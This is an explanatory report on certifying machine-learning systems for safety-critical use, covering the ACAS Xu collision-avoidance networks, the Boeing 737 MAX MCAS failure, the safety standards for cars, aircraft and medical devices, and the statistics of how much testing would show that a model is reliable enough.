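An aircraft can be highly automated without using machine learning. Autopilots have flown airliners for decades using rules that engineers wrote. In late 2026, Brazil certified a system that controls an Embraer airliner's pitch and bank during takeoff, according to AVweb's *Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System Earns Brazilian Certification*. AVweb describes the system as software-based and does not mention a learned model.

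Drones carry no passengers, so operators can accept more risk to the aircraft, but a drone can still hit a helicopter. By December 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration had approved more than 1,000 waivers for drones to fly beyond the operator's sight, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO). Most of these operations rely on position signals that other aircraft broadcast. At least one uses cameras, which probably depend on learned image recognition, though GAO does not specify the method.

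Researchers have also let learned models fly aircraft. The National Academies describe a racing drone that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. It had learned by trial and error on one course, and when the organisers changed the course slightly, human champions beat it easily. In 2024, the US defence research agency DARPA announced larger tests in which learned software flew a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Safety pilots in the modified jet could switch the software off, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights.

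### How the ACAS Xu networks work

The learned models that researchers have studied most closely in aviation are a set of small neural networks for collision avoidance. They imitate part of ACAS Xu (Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu), which helps a drone avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. The networks cover only horizontal manoeuvres and choose between five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

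The choice depends on seven inputs:

- the distance to the intruder, ρ
- the direction of the intruder, measured from the drone's heading, θ
- the intruder's heading, measured from the drone's heading, ψ
- the drone's speed, v_own
- the intruder's speed, v_int
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation, τ
- the previous advisory, a_prev, which helps to avoid needless changes of direction.

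The designers of ACAS Xu calculated the advisories in advance. They divided each input into steps and treated an encounter as a series of decisions with uncertain results. For every combination of inputs, they then gave each advisory a score, Q, which weighs the risk of collision against the disruption of an unnecessary turn. In flight, the system finds the nearest combination in the resulting table and picks the advisory *a* with the highest score:

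a* = argmax Q(ρ, θ, ψ, v_own, v_int, τ, a_prev, a)

The original table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018). A version with fewer steps still needs more than 2 gigabytes, because it stores five scores for each of 120 million combinations, or 600 million numbers. The team wanted to get below 120 megabytes so that ACAS Xu could run on older flight computers and nobody would have to certify new hardware.

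They did this by training networks to reproduce the scores. There are five possible previous advisories and nine ranges of τ, so the team trained 45 networks, one for each pairing. Each network takes the other five inputs, passes them through six layers of units and produces five scores. A unit adds up the weighted outputs of the layer before and replaces a negative total with zero. The public versions of the networks have 50 units in each layer, according to Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*. The number of parameters in one network is therefore:

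(5 × 50 + 50) + 5 × (50 × 50 + 50) + (50 × 5 + 5) = 13,305

All 45 networks together have about 600,000 parameters, a thousandth of the number of scores in the table.

A network can reproduce the scores closely and still choose the wrong turn, because the two best scores are often almost equal. Julian and colleagues therefore penalised errors more heavily when they made the best advisory look worse or another look better. In a larger network they trained first, this raised the share of turn advisories that matched the table from 72–74 percent to 90–94 percent.

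They then compared the final 45 networks with the table in 10 million simulated encounters:

| Result | Table | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | 1.47 | 1.45 |
| Chance of an alert | 67.1% | 65.1% |
| Chance that an advisory reverses direction | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Chance that an alert stops too early and resumes | 9.7% | 8.0% |

The networks did about as well as the table overall. If every encounter had equal weight, the collision rates correspond to 1,451 collisions with the networks and 1,472 with the table, a difference that could easily be chance. The networks vary smoothly between the table's steps and sometimes gave an earlier warning, so they were not simply a worse copy of it.

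### Why researchers use these networks, and why airlines do not

Boniol and colleagues compared five of the public networks with the tables point by point. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 percent of cases where the table's advisory was clear of conflict, but in only 57 to 70 percent of cases where the advisory was a turn.

An average hides this weakness, because most situations need no turn. If 95 percent of situations needed none, a network that was right in 98 percent of those and 60 percent of the rest would be right 96 percent of the time. But disagreement with the table does not always mean danger, since a weak left turn may avoid the intruder as well as a strong one. Some of the disagreement may also come from different versions of ACAS Xu, since Boniol's tables contain about 450 million combinations and the table that Julian's team described contains 120 million.

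The networks became a standard test case because they are public and small enough for mathematical analysis, and because researchers can compare their outputs with a table. It is also easy to state what they should do, such as issue an alert when an intruder is close. A later section covers what researchers have proved about them. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that no one had proved that an aircraft using them could never collide.

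ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft and airliners have other equipment, so this research does not mean that airliners use neural networks to avoid collisions. Even on drones, the certified logic is the set of tables, according to Boniol and colleagues. RTCA, a US body that writes aviation standards, published the performance standard for ACAS Xu in December 2020, according to sUAS News' *The New ACAS Xu MOPS DO-386* (2021). The standard is evidence that industry wants the system, but not that anyone has approved the networks.

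The original reason for using networks, to save memory, may also be disappearing. Boniol and colleagues stored the advisories as a decision diagram, a chain of yes-or-no tests that merges identical branches. This reduced each table from 944 megabytes to under 3 megabytes and gave exactly the same advisory for every combination in the table. A set of networks for one table needs only 0.5 megabytes, but at least 65 once engineers add a backup for the cases that the networks get wrong. However, the diagram does not keep the scores, so unlike the networks, it cannot yet handle several intruders at once.

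### What the accident record shows

No fatal airline accident is publicly known to have resulted from an error by a learned model. This is weak evidence that such models are safe, because airliners have hardly used them in roles where an error could cause a crash.

Investigators could also miss a model's part in an accident. If a maintenance model failed to flag a worn component, they might record the cause as poor maintenance. Many investigations leave no complete public record. IATA found that states had completed reports, as their international obligations require, for only 63 percent of accidents from 2019 to 2023, and for 19 percent of those in Africa.

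### The Boeing 737 MAX: a failure of conventional software

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, crashed and killed 346 people. This is the best-known software failure in recent aviation, and it involved no machine learning. Engineers had written every rule in the software, and it worked as they had designed it.

The MAX's engines are larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, which tends to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down when the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air seemed too steep. The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On the Lion Air flight, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots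 tried to raise it.

Boeing had misjudged the hazard. It rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had not tested this assumption with the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. US rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, so a rating of "catastrophic" would have ruled out a design that depended on one sensor.

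The review did not correct the mistake. During development, Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful, raising the limit on each movement of the tail surface from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and key FAA staff did not know about the change. After the first crash, the agency estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. It still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the fix.

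A learned model in the same position would probably have failed too, since even a perfect model cannot give the right answer if its only sensor is wrong. The case also weakens the claim that aviation's traditional methods are enough by themselves. Those methods depend on someone rating the hazard correctly, which is harder with a learned model because its designers may not know which situations will cause errors.

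### Why aviation has moved more slowly

A driverless car can often stop when its software cannot interpret a situation, although stopping is sometimes dangerous. An aircraft has to keep flying until it can land, so its designers have fewer safe fallbacks. A single failure in flight can also kill hundreds of people.

Approval also comes earlier in aviation. US car makers certify their own vehicles, and hospitals need no federal approval to use models they have developed, but an aircraft maker must convince a regulator before the equipment enters service. It has to link each thing the software does to a written requirement and show how the software behaves when sensors fail. This is difficult for a neural network because nobody writes its individual rules. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues found in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) that no certification method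 for learned software existed. Makers that sell in both Europe and the United States also face two sets of emerging rules, which *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) describes as complementary but different.

Aviation's safety record is one reason for caution. Fatal accidents fell from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, with hardly any help from learned models in critical roles. An airline that installs an unproven model therefore risks a very good record for an uncertain gain. Once approved, the same model might also fly on thousands of aircraft, as MCAS would have done.

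The argument against slow approval is that people also die before a useful system is approved. In January 2025, a PSA Airlines jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, and all 64 people on the jet died. The jet's equipment warned the crew of nearby traffic, but such equipment does not tell pilots to climb or descend when they are that close to the ground. It is unclear whether a camera system would have prevented the collision, which happened at night over a brightly lit city. Such a system could plausibly prevent other collisions, particularly between small aircraft whose pilots rely on their eyes to spot traffic.

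Caution is easier to justify for a model that controls an airliner than for one that only points out traffic, such as PilotEye. If PilotEye misses a glider, the pilot can still see it, unless the system has made the pilot look outside less often. Regulators could test whether it does in a trial with pilots, and approve such a system with less evidence than they would need for automatic control.

The possible gains are also larger where accidents are more common. In 2025, turboprops had 4.08 accidents per million flights, compared with 1.03 for jets. African airlines had 7.86, compared with 1.32 worldwide. Runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, were among the most common accidents. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* lists runway-overrun alerting among the first machine learning applications that EASA might approve. But long, expensive certification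 raises the price of such equipment, and the small operators that would benefit most may be the least able to afford it.

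## What do safety standards require, and why do learned models not fit them?

An aircraft maker that wants new software approved has to produce evidence that a regulator will accept, and safety standards set out what that evidence should be. Standards for cars, industrial machinery and medical devices work in much the same way. These standards were designed for software that consists of written rules, and some of the evidence they require does not exist for a learned model.

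### The common pattern

Most standards for safety-critical software follow the same steps. For conventional software that brakes for obstacles, the steps would look like this:

1. Engineers analyse the hazards, such as the car not braking for an obstacle, or braking hard on a motorway for no reason.
2. They assign an assurance level according to how bad each hazard is.
3. They write requirements. A general one ("brake for obstacles in the car's path") leads to detailed ones ("command full braking within 0.1 seconds when the distance falls below the stopping distance").
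4. They trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement, so that nothing is missing and nothing is there without a reason.
5. They test the code against the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests ran.
6. They keep the plans, reviews and test results as evidence for an assessor.

Engineers often draw these steps as a V. The requirements become more detailed down the left side, and the tests go up the right side, each checking the requirements at the same height.

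IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry. It covers 16 phases of a system's life, from the first concept to taking it out of service, and gives each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The car and railway standards adapt IEC 61508. Aviation standards have the same aim but do not build on it (Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*).

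ISO 26262, the car standard, has automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) from A to D. Engineers score each hazardous event for severity (1 to 3), exposure, meaning how often the situation arises (1 to 4), and controllability, meaning how hard it is for the driver to prevent the harm (1 to 3). The standard uses a table to turn these scores into a level, but adding them gives the same result. A total of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. For example, a failure to brake for a pedestrian might get the highest scores for severity and exposure. If a driver could usually brake in time, controllability might score 2, for a total of 9, or ASIL C. In a driverless car nobody can intervene, so controllability scores 3 and the same failure becomes ASIL D.

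DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, has levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives and level D software 26. IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, has three classes: A if no injury is possible, B if minor injury is possible, and C if death or serious injury is possible. Makers must document the detailed design of every unit in class C software, but not in class A software. US hospitals that develop models for their own use generally have no legal duty to follow IEC 62304.

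### Failure rates are for systems and hardware

Some of the standards, or the guidance that accompanies them, attach a maximum failure rate to each level. The rates apply to a whole system or to its hardware:

| Standard | Level | Target rate per hour | What the rate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Dangerous failures of a safety function in frequent or continuous use |
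| | SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | |
| | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | |
| | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | |
| ISO 26262 | ASIL A | none | Random hardware faults |
| | ASIL B and C | below 10⁻⁷ | |
| | ASIL D | below 10⁻⁸ | |
| Aviation (software under DO-178C) | Level D (minor) | below 10⁻³ | The failure of an aircraft system, per flight hour |
| | Level C (major) | below 10⁻⁵ | |
| | Level B (hazardous) | below 10⁻⁷ | |
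| | Level A (catastrophic) | below 10⁻⁹ | |
| IEC 62304 | Classes A to C | none | |

A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one dangerous failure in about 114,000 years of continuous operation. Even for whole systems, regulators treat such numbers with some caution. The FAA expects makers to show that the probability of a failure stays within limits that depend on its consequences, but its 1988 guidance described the numerical analysis as support for experienced judgement and a supplement to tests.

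Engineers do not measure software against these rates. Hardware parts fail partly at random, so engineers can test many of them and estimate how often they fail. Software does not wear out, but it fails whenever an input triggers a mistake in it, and every copy fails in the same way. The standards therefore address mistakes through the development process, requiring more reviews, tests and independent checks at higher levels. When makers choose the safety class of their software under IEC 62304, they must assume that it will fail. Level A certification is evidence that the maker followed a demanding process, not proof that the program fails less than once in a billion hours.

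Machine learning researchers mostly measure a model's error rate rather than prescribe how developers should build it. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues point out that 99 percent accuracy, which would be excellent in most uses of AI, is many orders of magnitude short of the strictest safety targets. For example, a pedestrian detector that processes ten images a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, and at 99 percent accuracy 360 of them are wrong. Most of these errors are harmless, because the next image corrects them or the pedestrian is far away. But the rate of dangerous failures stays below 10⁻⁸ per hour only if fewer than one in 36 billion of these errors causes such a failure.

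### Nobody can fully specify a pedestrian

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) looked for places where the car safety standard would have to treat a learned component differently from a programmed one. One of the deepest problems they found is the standard's assumption that engineers can fully specify what each component should do.

An engineer can write "identify pedestrians" as a requirement and trace it to the hazard of hitting one. The next level of the V needs a more detailed specification, but no list of rules covers everyone who might be on a road, including people in wheelchairs, in costumes, under umbrellas or half hidden by a parked van. A tumour is just as hard to define in terms of pixels, and radiologists sometimes disagree about whether a faint shadow is one. Salay and colleagues cite evidence that rules can only partly define such categories,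 which also need examples. The lack of a full specification is the main reason for using machine learning, since engineers who could write one could also write the program.

Developers can partly specify what a model should do. For example, a rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall can remove some false detections, but it doesn't help detect a pedestrian the model has missed. Developers can also specify the training data, such as the number of images taken at night, and check that the data they collect meet the specification. This shows that the data match the plan, but not that the plan included every situation that matters. Uber's designers, for example, had not planned for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing, as one did in Tempe.

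The same problem limits what compliance can show in medicine. Epic's first sepsis score was a short formula, and a programmer could have implemented it under IEC 62304 without a mistake, but it would still have missed most of the patients with sepsis at Michigan.

### No line of code answers to a requirement

In conventional software, an assessor can trace a line of code to the requirement it implements. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, conclude that this is practically impossible for a neural network. Its behaviour depends mainly on its weights, and nobody can match individual weights to functions. Even in one of the small ACAS Xu networks, an engineer could not identify the weights responsible for a strong left turn.

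Some methods give a partial view of what a network has learned. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, describe one that highlights the parts of an image that influence a steering network. It showed that the network had learned to use lanes, road edges and parked vehicles, which is some reassurance that it does not rely on irrelevant parts of the image. However, nobody has shown that such explanations are complete, and developers mostly use them to improve their networks, not to support a safety assessment.

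Traceability is even harder in an end-to-end design. ISO 26262 is written for software divided into small components with stable functions, which an assessor can understand one at a time. Even if parts of an end-to-end network take on separate functions, retraining on slightly different data can rearrange them. Salay and colleagues therefore recommend that the standard not encourage end-to-end learning and allow learned models only as individual components.

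They also counted how much of the standard would still apply. ISO 26262 lists 75 software techniques, 34 of which concern individual units. About 40 percent of those 34, such as the rule against using the same variable name for more than one purpose, make no sense for a learned model. Others transfer directly, such as fault injection, which testers can do by cutting a network's connections or changing its weights at random. But most of the highly recommended techniques that transfer without change are for the lower assurance levels, where a failure matters least.

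### One test can cover a whole network

Code coverage, the share of a program that ran during testing, is the clearest example of how a useful measure can lose its meaning. It is meant to find code that no test has reached. Such code may do something nobody asked for, or it may be a sign that a test or requirement is missing.

DO-178C requires a stricter form of coverage at each higher level. At level C, the tests have to run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), where the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose that a car brakes if an obstacle is ahead and the car is closing in on it, or if the driver presses the pedal. Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

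| Test | Obstacle ahead | Closing in | Pedal pressed | Car brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the obstacle, tests 1 and 3 only in whether the car is closing in, and tests 3 and 4 only in the pedal. If the programmer had written "or" instead of "and", tests 2 and 3 would both reveal the mistake.

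The code that runs a typical neural network is much simpler. For every unit in every layer, it repeats the same few lines:

```
total = bias + sum of (weight × input)
if total < 0:
    total = 0
pass total to the next layer
```

Any input makes the program run every line. An ACAS Xu network has 300 such units, and for almost any input some totals will be negative and others positive, so the "if" will be true for some units and false for others. Because the "if" contains only one condition, a single test also achieves full MC/DC, the level A measure. If someone replaced all the weights with random numbers, the network would be useless, but one test would still cover its code completely. Julian and colleagues simulated 10 million encounters, and they could have learned nothing from code coverage after the first.

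Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) confirmed this in *DeepXplore*, where one randomly chosen input achieved 100 percent code coverage for most of the networks they tested. They proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, the share of units whose output rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test. By this measure, the single input covered less than 10 percent.

Neuron coverage is also easy to satisfy. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) describes an experiment in which 25 random images of handwritten digits activated nearly all the units in a digit classifier, but the tests missed several kinds of wrong behaviour. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) therefore adapts MC/DC to the inside of a network. In one version, testers must show that units in one layer can each independently affect a unit in the next layer.

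*Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) gives reasons to doubt that measures of this kind help much. A condition in ordinary code has a meaning, such as "obstacle ahead", but nobody can decide in advance what an individual unit in a network will stand for. Applying the original MC/DC to a network's units is no better, because full coverage is either trivial or intractable, depending on the type of unit. A network with 300 units that can each be on or off has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations, though many of them can never occur. The paper instead proposes dividing up the inputs and checking that the tests include different combinations of conditions, such as rain at night. This is closer to what a safety engineer wants to know, but it depends on someone having thought of the conditions that matter.

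### Data set the behaviour, and small changes can matter

When programmers change one function in conventional software, they can trace which requirements the change affects and repeat the relevant tests. Retraining a network, however, can change every weight. Training again on the same data may even give a different result, according to Salay and colleagues, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

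This problem particularly affects customised models. Version 2 of Epic's sepsis score is one program if an assessor looks only at its code, but a different program in each hospital if the assessor also counts the locally fitted parameters.

DO-178C has a category for data files that change what software does without changing its code, such as configuration tables. The maker has to verify all the behaviour that results from the file. That is practical for a short table, but Dmitriev and colleagues consider it impossible for a large network, so they advise against putting the weights in this category.

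Learned models can also fail when an input changes slightly. Testers of conventional software assume that similar inputs lead to similar behaviour unless the code contains a rule that separates them. If no rule depends on brightness, a test in normal daylight is reasonable evidence of how the software will behave in slightly weaker daylight. Pei and colleagues found that a steering network correctly turned left on one image of a road but turned right, towards the guard rail, when they darkened the image slightly. They found such cases by searching for inputs on which several networks with the same task disagreed. Across 15 networks, the search took about a second per error on average on a laptop.

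These tests used recorded data, and a real car would probably receive many more images before it reached the guard rail. But the result shows why passing tests is weaker evidence for a network than for ordinary code.

### ISO 21448: harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake. A learned model can also cause harm without malfunctioning. For example, when a Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, the software's normal behaviour was wrong for the situation.

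ISO 21448 covers such cases in road vehicles, under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It appeared as a preliminary specification in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) explains what the 2019 version adds to ISO 26262. Engineers must also analyse hazards that come from limited performance, poor awareness of the surroundings, confusing controls and foreseeable misuse, such as a test operator looking at her phone because the car usually drives well.

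The standard sorts situations by whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them. Developers first address the known unsafe situations by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive. They also search for unknown unsafe situations through tests, simulation and driving, and repeat the process with those they find until the remaining risk is acceptable. For Waymo, deep water on a faster road became a known unsafe situation after the flood in San Antonio.

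ISO 21448 improves on ISO 26262 alone because developers no longer have to pretend that a perception model has a complete specification, and they have to look for situations the model cannot handle. However, it leaves the hardest technical questions open. According to Mohseni and colleagues, it treats the model as a black box and recommends improving its performance and robustness, which is an unsolved research problem. Developers also cannot count the situations they have not thought of, so they can only estimate the remaining risk statistically, which takes a very large amount of driving for rare hazards. Waymo's repeated trouble with freeway construction zones suggests that finding one unsafe situation may not help with similar ones.

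ISO 21448 does not apply to hospitals or aircraft. Medical device makers have a partial equivalent in ISO 14971, the risk management standard that accompanies IEC 62304. ISO 14971 requires them to consider hazards in normal use as well as after a fault.

### What practitioners thought in 2017

Before ISO 21448 existed, Borg, Englund and colleagues held six workshops with engineers from Swedish companies, including Volvo's car and truck makers, about using deep neural networks to detect animals and other objects on the road. In *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), they concluded that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature" of such networks.

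The participants could not agree on basic questions, such as what full test coverage would mean for a network. They also asked whether a wrong classification could count as a hardware failure, in which case the target rates for hardware would apply and give engineers a number to aim for. The comparison is weak because random hardware faults mostly affect one car at a time, while a flaw in a network can affect every car that uses it.

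In July and August 2017 the team also surveyed 49 practitioners, of whom 20 worked mainly on cars and 14 in aerospace. Twenty-nine said their organisations regarded machine learning as particularly difficult to verify and validate, and only ten thought their organisations were well prepared to do so. The respondents considered simulated test cases the most promising solution, whereas the research papers the team reviewed mostly proposed mathematical proofs, control theory or statistical methods. None of those papers offered a solution to the problem of specifying requirements.

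The survey is small, and the team recruited respondents through its own network and LinkedIn groups. None claimed to be an expert in machine learning, and eight had no knowledge of it, so some of the difficulty they reported may have come from unfamiliarity. The conclusion about ISO 26262 came from the workshops and the literature, not from the survey, and concerned the standard's first edition. Borg and colleagues expected that closing the gap would take new standards, not just revisions, and standards bodies have since written some specifically for machine learning.

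### Where the standards leave room

ISO 26262 does not ban learned models, despite these mismatches. It mostly recommends techniques, and a developer who uses a different one can explain why it meets the same requirement. Salay and colleagues would extend this principle by having the standard describe the purpose of each technique. For example, the rule about variable names is meant to make mistakes easier to see, and developers of a learned model could look for another way to do that. The weakness is that someone has to judge whether the substitute works as well, and there is little experience of this with neural networks.

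Another option is to use learned models only where a failure would do little harm. Dmitriev and colleagues reviewed each objective in DO-178C and found that a neural network could meet all the objectives for level D, where a failure would only slightly reduce safety margins or add to the crew's work. They assume that the network does not keep learning in flight, and that its developers write ordinary requirements for what it should do and test it against them. The developers then hand over the trained network as a finished design, which programmers turn into code. In DO-178C's terms, the network takes the place of the detailed requirements, and level D has no objectives for detailed requirements or for code coverage.

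This is a legitimate reading of the standard, and it could allow useful advisory systems without waiting for new rules. But it works because level D omits the checks that a network would fail, so the same approach would not work at level A.

A third option is to check the model's outputs with conventional software. IEC 61508 describes a "safety bag", a separate monitor that checks each output and blocks the unsafe ones. The monitor, rather than the model, is then the safety function that has to comply with the standard. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues cite a railway signalling system that reached SIL 4 this way, although its AI was an optimisation method, not a neural network.

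A safety bag works best when engineers can state in a few rules what is unsafe. If a model recommends the dose for an infusion pump, a simple program can reject anything above the maximum for the patient's weight. But if a model decides whether there is a pedestrian ahead, the safety bag needs its own way of detecting pedestrians. It could instead brake for anything solid in the car's path, as radar-based braking does. It would then also brake for harmless objects, and unnecessary hard braking can cause a crash.

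## How much testing would show that a model is safe enough?

The amount of testing needed depends mostly on how rare failures must be. About 3,000 suitable patients are enough to test whether a diagnostic model misses no more than one serious case in 1,000. No feasible test is long enough to show that an aircraft system fails catastrophically no more than once in a billion hours. Driverless cars fall in between, because a company needs thousands of cars on the road before it can collect enough miles to learn much about the rate of deaths.

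### The rule of three

Suppose that a model has the same probability *p* of failing in every trial, and that the trials are independent. A trial can be a patient, a mile or an hour of flight. The chance that the model gets through one trial is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets through *n* trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers choose *n* so that a model exactly at the tolerable limit would have only a 5 percent chance of a clean test:

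(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. If the model gets through all *n* trials, the testers can claim with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below *p*. This means that a model with a failure rate of *p* or higher would pass such a test at most one time in 20, not that the model has a 95 percent chance of being safe.

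| Use | Tolerable limit | Test without a single failure |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic model | 1 serious miss in 1,000 cases | 2,995 cases |
| Driverless car | 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles | 272 million miles |
| Critical aircraft system | 1 catastrophic failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |

The road figure is the US death rate for 2025 from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). The aviation figure is the target for the most critical aircraft systems. One aircraft flying continuously would take about 340,000 years to complete three billion hours, and a thousand aircraft would take about 340 years.

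The diagnostic test has to include many patients without the disease, because a model can only miss a disease in patients who have it. If 7 percent of patients have sepsis, as in the 2021 Michigan study, a hospital needs about 43,000 hospitalisations to find 2,995 with sepsis. The Michigan study included 38,455 hospitalisations, so it would have been slightly too small.

A model whose failure rate is below the limit can also fail the test. If its true rate is half the limit, it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3/p trials without a failure. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74 percent. Testers can allow one failure if they extend the test to about 4.7/p trials, or two if they extend it to about 6.3/p.

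### Why testing cannot reach one failure in a billion hours

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, explains why engineers can give software a failure probability even though it does not wear out. A program's answer to a given input is either right or wrong, but inputs from the outside world are unpredictable, so failures occur at random.

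A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would be ten times as reliable as the target in the table requires. On average, testers would wait 1.1 million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

Developers normally correct a program when it fails, and they can use the trend in its failure rate to predict how reliable it will become. Butler and Finelli did this for an experimental program that at first failed on 98 percent of inputs and, after five corrections, on 0.08 percent. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For five other programs, it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

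Frequent faults show up first, so each remaining fault is harder to find and removing it helps less. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. In the paper's own example, a control system's average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units during testing. Over the same period, the total testing time rose from 22 times that average to 70 times.

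Engineers might try to avoid the problem by running several separately written programs and letting them vote. If two programs each failed once in 100,000 times, and their failures were independent, they would fail together only once in ten billion. But some inputs are hard for everyone, so programs written by different teams tend to fail on the same ones. Experiments cited by Littlewood and Strigini found that the combination was more reliable than a single version, but much less reliable than independence would imply. Measuring how often the programs fail together again requires testing for a very rare event.

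The target of one failure per billion hours is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a system this reliable would still have about a 10 percent chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. They concluded that engineers might build software that meets the target but would not know it until the software had been in service for a very long time.

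Software testing is still useful, because this argument is about extreme targets. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least some useful cases, and may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands. Testers can check a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands by running 30,000 demands without a failure, and the plant needs other protection for the remaining risk.

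### How far a driverless car would have to drive

In 2016, two researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, applied the same reasoning to cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, used the US rates for 2013, which were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Each row below answers a different question with 95 percent confidence:

| What the test should show | Miles for deaths | Miles for injuries | Miles for crashes |
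|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for humans, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than for humans, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 11 billion miles come from a formula in which H is the human death rate per mile and λ is the cars' true rate:

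n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ)]²

The 1.645 keeps the chance of wrongly declaring an improvement at 5 percent, and the 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. The required distance grows quickly as the difference between the two rates shrinks. An improvement of 5 percent would require 215 billion miles. If the cars halved the death rate, the formula would give about 1.1 billion miles, though the formula is a rough guide when the expected number of deaths is so small.

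Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Derek Jones, a software researcher, called this kind of calculation "silly" in a mailing-list debate, because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company can show before regulators allow mass use. A fleet of 100,000 cars can provide evidence only after that decision.

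Both are right, but they answer different questions, as Waymo's record illustrates. Its cars had covered 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026, which is close to the minimum needed to assess the rate of deaths. That minimum would be enough only if no crash had killed anyone and every mile counted as evidence about the current software. Driving 11 billion miles would take the fleet more than a century at its October 2025 rate of two million miles a week.

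The human benchmark also changes. The US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.19 in 2024. It was 1.02 in the first half of 2026, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026). At that rate, the minimum test rises to 294 million miles.

### What weakens even a large test

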